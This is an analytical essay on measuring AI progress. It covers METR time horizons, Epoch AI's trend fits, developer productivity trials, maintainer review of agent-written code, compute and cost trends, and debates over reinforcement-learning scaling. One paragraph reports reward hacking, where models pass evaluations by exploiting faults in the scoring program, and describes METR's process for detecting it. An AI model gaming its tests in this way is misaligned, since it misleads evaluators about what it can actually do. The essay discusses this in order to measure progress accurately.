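In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four metrics for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each, with y as the score and t as the time in years.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant speed |
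| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, then a new constant speed |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a date chosen from the data | Speed changes once at most |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Speed rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Speed rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Speed keeps rising, at a rate that depends on p |
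| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Speed grows by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts, using a method called expanding-window validation. For the ECI, it first fitted every curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured each one's error on later scores. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves and repeated the process until the data ran out. Before looking at the results, Epoch AI chose the error over the six months after each cutoff as its main measure.

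Epoch AI also checked whether a few data points determined which curve ranked first. It left out one model at a time, or a tenth of the days, and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials stayed in the group of best performers. It repeated the exercise with different rules for which models to include, partly because companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress. The broad conclusions did not change.

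On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, progress since 2023 clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line. Across the three measures, the best fit came from separate trends for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The effects of more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer can't be separated in this data, because developers began to increase both at about the same time.

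On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit the data best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If that explains the result, the acceleration is narrower than the other three metrics suggest, since those rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The test may instead have been too weak to detect a change, because the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models. Epoch AI offers both explanations, but its data don't show which is correct.

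The more important uncertainty is whether AI progress sped up once, as the reasoning split describes, or keeps accelerating, as described by the hyperbola, sometimes called a "singularity" curve. Epoch AI found that several other accelerating curves also predicted well on individual metrics, so it could not determine a growth rate.

A few years of data can't settle whether AI progress is following a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose an index rises by 30 points in three years along a hyperbola that becomes infinite in year ten. The best-fitting quadratic would stay within about 0.1 points of it over those three years, while real models' scores scatter around any trend by far more than that. The curves would separate clearly only much closer to year ten. By year nine, the hyperbola would have risen by about 630 points and the quadratic by about 150.

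METR points out that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. But reasoning models arrived only a few months before that period ended. The true shape is even harder to determine because there is no interval scale, a point Lewis (2026) stresses in *General capability*.

The ECI scores published since April fit the steady line fairly well. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153 in November 2025, so the top score rose by 13 points in less than a year. That is close to the trend of 14 points a year for reasoning models, though some further acceleration would fit as well. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have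 since taken the top places, as Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

A single score doesn't show how a model's abilities differ between fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index but 164 on the software version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress at the recent rate.

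### Why horizons above 16 hours became unreliable

METR has too few long tasks to measure how much the newest models have improved. Most tasks in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's progress report for February 2026. The revised set has more long tasks, but none takes over 30 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. METR added its 16-hour warning on 8 May 2026, along with the result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

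To measure a model's time horizon accurately, a test needs many tasks that the model fails and many that it completes. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, the results do little to limit how long its horizon could be. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was more than twice the length of the longest task.

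At this range, choices about the analysis also matter much more. Barry tried many reasonable alternatives on Opus 4.6, with these results.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use the same slope, β, for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
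| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, giving the model a better record on short tasks counterintuitively shortens its horizon. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so it fits the data badly if the model carelessly fails a few of them. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, which also raises the predicted success on long tasks. Without them, the curve can be steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. In March 2026, METR also corrected an error in its own method, a penalty that favoured shallow curves. The correction reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

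The effect of the public tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one problem that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the improvement is real. Even so, a handful of tasks added almost five hours to the time horizon.

The task lengths are another source of error. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The longest lengths on the list are likely to be overestimates, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. This inflates the horizons of the best models. The correction in the table is very rough, and Barry could not rule out a reduction anywhere between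 zero and 60%.

Reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task properly, can also inflate the horizon. A model might, for example, exploit a fault in the scoring program. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review those runs and change the scores where necessary. Undetected hacks distort the estimate most on long tasks because there are so few of them. If five RE-Bench tasks can shift the estimate by hours, a few undetected hacks could too. In the January revision, METR changed or removed some tasks because they were easy to hack.

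These errors affect the estimated speed of progress much less. If Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon, the implied doubling time since GPT-4o is about 92 days. Using the lowest figure in the table, 5 hours 20 minutes, raises it only to about 110 days. A blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found the same pattern across the whole trend. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

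ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, the horizons of the best models would be too low, and progress would have been even faster than the chart suggests.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. They added some tasks that were far longer than the old ones and others that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

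*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal credits the first figure to the news site The Information.

A working week is about 40 hours, longer than any task in the previous set. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would bring the horizon to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. The best models reached about twice that weeks before the year ended, so the old doubling time of seven months no longer describes them. Going from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 40 hours also took almost three doublings in at most a year, or about four months each. This is only a rough check, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

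It is less clear that the pace is still increasing. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls inside METR's January interval of 107 to 161 days for models since 2023. The faster trend seems to have continued, possibly with a slight further increase in pace.

Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of the results useful. In another, they had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Both tasks depend on judgement, and designing a good test is an ordinary part of AI research. Models have had much less practice at this kind of work, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply when no program can check whether an answer is right.

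Models are improving at these tasks too. Newsroom America reports that METR rated the best designs of a year ago "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". The bar presumably marks a competent attempt rather than a test that METR would actually run, since otherwise the rating would conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful.

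Two such grades rank the newer models above the older ones but don't measure the gap, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them or tell whether the improvement was faster or slower than in coding. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The evidence for a doubling time of about four months therefore comes almost entirely from work that a computer can check.

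## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

Test designers need tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check. In most paid work, the instructions are vague, some of the relevant facts exist only in a colleague's memory, and somebody has to judge whether the result is good enough. If AI improves faster at tidy tasks than at messy ones, rapid gains on tests overstate its progress at work.

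AI may simply be worse at messy work than tests suggest, or it may also be improving more slowly there. Only slower improvement would change the estimated pace. Suppose the time horizon on tests is r times the horizon on real work. If the test horizon doubles every T months and r doubles every R months, the real horizon doubles every T* months, where

1/T* = 1/T − 1/R.

If the horizon on tests doubles every four months and the gap between tests and real work doubles every year, the horizon on real work doubles every six months. If the gap grows as fast as the test horizon, the horizon on real work doesn't grow.

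### Trials with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial at METR, is the best-known evidence of a gap between gains on tests and gains in real work. It followed 16 developers through 246 real tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had sped them up by 20%.

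The best models of the time could solve, without help, 40–52% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that checks solutions with automatic tests. A model could evidently do well on it and still slow down people who knew their code intimately. Such people probably have less to gain from AI than most, so the 19% slowdown shouldn't be applied to programmers in general. The trial casts more lasting doubt on surveys in which people estimate how much time AI saves them.

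METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Trial began | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates point towards a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people pickier. Some developers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so it was hard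 to measure how long each task took.

These problems probably hide some of the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by an outside analyst (TFD, 2026), estimated a 6% speed-up across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. The tasks developers held back were presumably of that kind. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) took the new data to suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". That seems likely, but that conclusion rests on METR's interviews and its reasoning about the bias as much as on the measured times. Developers' reluctance to work without AI shows that they value it, but the first trial showed that people can value a tool that slows them down.

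### Code that passes tests but fails review

In another study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and all but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included those 31 to see whether the tests reject good code, and found that the tests had done so on only one of 27 problems.

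Maintainers disagree with one another, and a strict reviewer would make any author look bad. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the AI results by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The score under human review averaged 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score across the five models. Some of the rejected code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the software or didn't solve the problem.

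METR found much weaker evidence that the gap was widening. The score under human review rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a widening gap. On scikit-learn, the gap narrowed. In some cases, the remaining failures also became less serious. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were matters of style.

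The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. On the other hand, it told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier to pass than a real one. The study is good evidence that a benchmark score of 60% doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of a project's issues, but it offers little evidence of how fast that ability is growing.

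### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) covers real requests that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents' success rates without human help rose as follows.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
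| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) carries a description saying that agents fail 75% of such coding tasks. This overstates the failure rate, because the 75% includes tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in. The gap between the two success rates also doesn't fit a simple division between checkable and uncheckable work, since a program can test serving code fairly well.

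An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), describes how the company judged success at that time. An AI classifier read the records of each session, estimated how long a person would have needed and decided whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which could make the agents look more capable than they are, because tasks with clear outcomes are more like test questions. Tasks could count as successes even if a person had intervened, and over half of the successes in the four-to-eight-hour band had needed at least one intervention.

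OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) says that part of the improvement could also come from OpenAI's researchers making better choices about which tasks to delegate.

METR's formula can turn the four percentages into rough time horizons if we assume that typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, near the middle of each band. On that assumption, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. That is not much slower than the pace on METR's tests. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16.

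The result for the 80% horizon is fragile because it depends on extending a curve based on tasks of several hours down to tasks of 15 minutes. If agents had succeeded at 15% rather than 13% of the longer tasks in March, the 80% horizon would have almost tripled by October, and the 50% horizon would have doubled every 3.6 months.

### Naam's case against the charts

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from tests by converting a model's ECI score into an estimated horizon. For the models the two companies actually used, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. For the frontier as of 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, compared with roughly 12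 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolation or *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, had implied. He blames the need for automatic grading, which pushes test designers towards clear-cut tasks even within computer science. He credits METR with understanding the problem and trying to fix it.

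A 26.7-hour horizon at 80% success is an extrapolation well beyond what METR's old tasks could measure, so part of the gap may come from the conversion rather than the tests. But the conversion can't explain all of it, because by November METR had used longer tasks to estimate the best models' 50% horizon at about 40 hours, some 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes that OpenAI's figures imply.

A common reply is that people delegate harder tasks as models improve, which holds down the success rate even if the models get much better. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that people do delegate harder tasks. Among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. This shift would badly distort a success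 rate calculated over all tasks together, but it matters less for OpenAI's figures because the company compares tasks of similar estimated length. It would lower the success rate on four-hour tasks, for example, only if researchers were delegating harder four-hour tasks, and they might equally have learned which ones an agent can handle, which would raise the rate.

Another reply is that some tasks are impossible for anyone. A researcher may ask an agent to repair something that isn't broken, or to get a result that the data don't contain. Such tasks shorten an 80% horizon far more than one might expect. Suppose a share u of tasks at every length is impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the agent must then succeed at 0.8/(1 − u) of the possible ones. With a success curve as shallow as Claude Opus 4.6's (β of about 0.6), the horizons shrink by these factors.

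| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon shorter by a factor of | 50% horizon shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 15% | 10 | 1.8 |
| 18% | 46 | 2.1 |
| 20% | no 80% horizon exists | 2.3 |

If just under a fifth of real requests were impossible, that alone could produce Naam's 33-fold gap. A share that high is plausible, given that METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. But impossible tasks would only roughly halve the 50% horizon, so they can't explain most of the 18-fold gap at 50%.

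The two measures also define success and length differently. METR gives an agent complete instructions and lets it work alone until a program checks the result. A researcher at OpenAI may give a one-line request and clarify it later, after which the agent no longer counts as succeeding without help. A defender of Naam could fairly answer that incomplete instructions are what make work messy.

The difference in how the measures count human time could be even larger. METR's task lengths come largely from professionals who are new to the code. On the software fixes that Kwa and colleagues timed, these outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's software, a two-hour task there might take METR's testers 10 to 36 hours. That would reduce the 18-fold gap at 50% to about fourfold at most, and might eliminate it. The range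 comes from a single small set of fixes, so it shows only that the difference in counting could explain a substantial part of the gap.

This reply is a better defense of METR's measurements than of the conclusions people draw from them. A company that wants to know whether AI can do its employees' work has to compare AI with those employees, who already know the code, so the shorter horizon is the right one to use.

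If these differences stayed the same size, none of them would slow the growth of the real-work horizon, and there is little evidence that they are growing. Naam may be right that agents are improving slowly at an 80% success rate, since a small share of remaining failures can keep that horizon short for a long time. At 50%, OpenAI's figures are consistent with a pace close to the one on tests. Comparable figures are missing from Anthropic, whose models may be ahead. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

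### The record of discoveries

Counting new discoveries avoids many of these problems, because nobody chose the open questions of science to suit an AI. If AI has become much more useful in research, the rate of discoveries should rise wherever people use it. In an August 2026 contribution to METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for such a rise in public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. But the number of security flaws found also rises when more people search for them, and a count of theorems gives a routine result the same weight as a famous one.

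The most famous results came after that note, on 6 October, when OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics from an internal model. As the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), it included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even slightly better approximations than the standard ones is intractable.

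Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of n true-or-false variables makes every clause of a logical formula true, where each clause involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that any algorithm needs at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest formulas, for some fixed δ above zero. The refutation is an algorithm that needs only 2^(o(n)) steps, where o(n) becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the proof came with a computer-checked version and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reported that one of its internal models had found the core of the company's own refutation without human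 input.

In November, mathematicians and AI together proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

These results show that AI can solve problems whose answers are not in its training data, including some that the best human specialists had worked on for decades. They also show that AI can go from answering test questions to doing original research, at least in mathematics.

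But proofs may also be easier to check than any other work people do. A program such as Lean can confirm every step of a proof written in its formal language, so developers can reward a model for correct mathematics without relying on human judgment. If a model tries a thousand approaches and only one works, the checker can identify it. A company has no comparable way to find the one good strategy among a thousand.

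Even in mathematics, people still had to check and correct some of the output. The Rundown AI reports that the day after OpenAI's October release, the company revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

We also can't calculate a success rate from the discoveries, because the companies' failed attempts are mostly unknown. And a burst of discoveries that autumn doesn't prove that AI was improving faster then. If many famous problems are about equally hard, a model that improves steadily will solve none of them for years and then several within a few months.

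### Progress on work that is hard to check

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that the sceptics mistake models being worse at some tasks for models improving slowly at them. One example is a benchmark from the non-profit Redwood Research, in which experts and models each score over a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continued, the models would match human experts in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd adds that tasks vary in how easily they can be checked, and that skills learned on easily checked tasks carry over to others.

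This is good evidence against the claim that AI improves only at coding and mathematics. It is weaker evidence about messy work, because Redwood had to make judgement checkable to build its benchmark. Experts scored arguments so that a program could compare the model's scores with theirs. The test measures how well a model evaluates an argument somebody else has written, not how well it decides which argument is worth making. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. When METR had models try to design new tests, the best results were only borderline, which supports that possibility.

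In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers described a similar weakness, criticising the agents' research judgement and complaining about "AI slop", or large amounts of careless output. Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to the best agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and the developer trial is a reason to distrust such answers, but people seldom value a tool that highly if it works only on test questions. The interviewees credited humans with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from its main body of text.

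## What drove the faster pace, and can it last?

A developer can improve a language model by training it with more compute, using more efficient algorithms, finding better data, adding reinforcement learning after the initial training, or letting the finished model work longer on each answer. Training compute and algorithms had been improving quickly for years before progress sped up in 2024. Large-scale reinforcement learning and very long working times were new, and both grew from almost nothing.

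### Effective compute

Researchers often combine compute and algorithms in one quantity, effective compute:

E = C × A.

C is training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how many times more operations the methods of a chosen starting year would need to get the same result. Better data usually counts towards A, because it lets a model learn more from each operation.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Bengio and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make training 2.5 times as efficient each year. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. At these rates, a leading model a year later would take 2.5 × 10^27 operations, and matching it with Grok 4's methods would take 6.25 × 10^27. Effective compute, which combines both gains, would have grown 12.5-fold,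 and compute would account for nearly two-thirds of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

Steady growth at that rate doesn't by itself explain the faster pace since 2024. On the crude assumption that a model's score rises by the same number of points each time effective compute doubles, moving from 6 ECI points a year to 14 would require effective compute to grow by 12.5^(14/6), or about 360-fold, every year. With training compute still growing fivefold, algorithms would have to improve about 70-fold a year to make up the rest. Ordinary algorithmic progress probably didn't speed up that much, so reinforcement learning and longer answers are the obvious candidates to explain the faster pace.

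### Slower growth in chips, cheaper answers

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", but growth in the supply of computing power slowed while progress in the models sped up. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the success of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and any slowdown could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

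The surge of 2023 may have contributed to the faster progress of 2024, since companies need time to install chips and train models on them. But that delayed effect should have worn off by now, and the faster pace has continued.

Raw computing power also understates what the newest chips can do. Running agents depends heavily on memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

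The price of using AI has fallen much faster than the supply of chips has grown. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

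Better hardware explains only a small part of this. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a factor of almost nine a year for everything else, including smaller models that learn from the answers of larger ones, shorter reasoning and competition between sellers. The rate also varies. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall about 75-fold a year when a score is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold for another.

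Neither figure is evidence that AI progress is accelerating. Coarser data suggest that prices have fallen at about the same pace since late 2021, well before 2024. Both figures also measure what it costs a company to repeat something AI could already do, not how soon AI can do something new.

### Power, chips, data and money

The leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the world's total AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. A company can keep this up only by taking a larger share of the total. If its computing power grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.6-fold, its share rises by about half each year. At that rate, a company that starts with a tenth of the world's AI computing power would need all of it in a little over five years.

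The record for computing capacity at a single AI data center has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026), though Cottier did not expect that to continue without a pause. One recent record-holder, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing capacity of roughly 700,000 H100 chips, uses about 1.1 gigawatts of power and cost $35 billion.

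Three more years of doubling every seven months would multiply that capacity by 35. If the cost of computing power keeps falling at Somala's rate, the site would cost about $370 billion. OpenAI's data centres tripled their power capacity each year while quadrupling their computing power, so computing power per watt rose by about a third a year. At that rate, the site would need roughly 16 gigawatts. AI computing worldwide now draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Companies can spread a training run over several sites, which makes it easier to connect enough power but doesn't reduce the total cost.

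Chip supply is also tight. The same research group found that the bottlenecks in 2025 were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the parts that surround the processor, rather than the processors themselves. Output can still rise quickly. The total computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom shipped for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Data is harder to quantify. People don't write five times as much text each year, so companies can't expand their stock of human writing as fast as their training runs. Reinforcement learning gets around this by letting a model learn from its own attempts, but it requires many tasks with checkable results.

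Money may become the tightest limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep increasing it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in that quarter, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to about $640 billion a year. Only very fast revenue growth could pay for that, so the financial limit depends on how useful the models turn out to be.

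### Why the speed-up might be temporary

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argued that reinforcement learning had been a bargain only because companies started with so little of it. Training OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, cost perhaps 1% more than training the model underneath. If reinforcement learning uses r times as much compute as pretraining, ten times more of it multiplies the total training cost by

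(1 + 10r)/(1 + r).

| Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | Total training cost rises by a factor of |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 |
| From 10% to equal | 1.8 |
| From equal to 10 times | 5.5 |
| From 10 to 100 times | 9.2 |

A company can make the first two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning within a year or so without spending much more in total. After that, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the whole budget. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind and might manage one more cheap tenfold increase.

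He also argued that each increase yields little improvement. On charts that OpenAI published with o1, using 100 times as much compute to answer questions raised the score on AIME, a school mathematics contest, from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising it from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much.

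Ord then compared this with pretraining, which grew about 100-fold with each GPT generation. Earlier research suggests that 100 times more training has about the same effect as 1,000 times more compute per answer. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found a similar trade-off, in which a tenfold cut in training requires about 25 times as much compute per answer. Combining the two comparisons, Ord concluded that a gain the size of a GPT generation would need a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. He estimated that companies had already made one such increase while at most doubling their total training cost. A second would multiply the total cost by a million.

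That would leave longer answers as the main way to improve models with more compute. Ord considers this less attractive because a company pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he argues that most of the recent improvement came from longer answers.

Some evidence from 2025 fits his account. Greenblatt had thought a huge increase in reinforcement learning might produce a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes.

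### Two replies to Ord

Ryan Greenblatt responds in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that longer tasks naturally take more work. Suppose a person costs $50 an hour and an AI does a one-hour task for $1. If a newer model does a ten-hour task for $10, the cost per task has risen tenfold, but the AI still costs 2% as much as the person, so this kind of growth can continue. If the newer model needed $400 for the ten-hour task, it would cost 80% as much as the person, and further gains of that sort would soon make the AI more expensive than the person.

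Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, with exceptions such as the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He illustrated the argument with made-up data, so it shows what to measure rather than what happened. Todd's estimate of real prices in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* supports him. In the spring of 2026, Todd estimates, Anthropic's coding tools could do a one-hour task for about 30 cents, compared with $30 for a person. Developers could therefore use about 100 times as much compute per task before the tools cost as much as a person.

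Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning works largely by making longer answers useful, but disputes how long the extra cost of those answers lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (fragments of text) to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost.

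Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points on charts that describe OpenAI's early methods and have no numbers on the compute axis. In one published experiment, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as a standard one, though at a much smaller scale. OpenAI also had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was such a small part of its budget.

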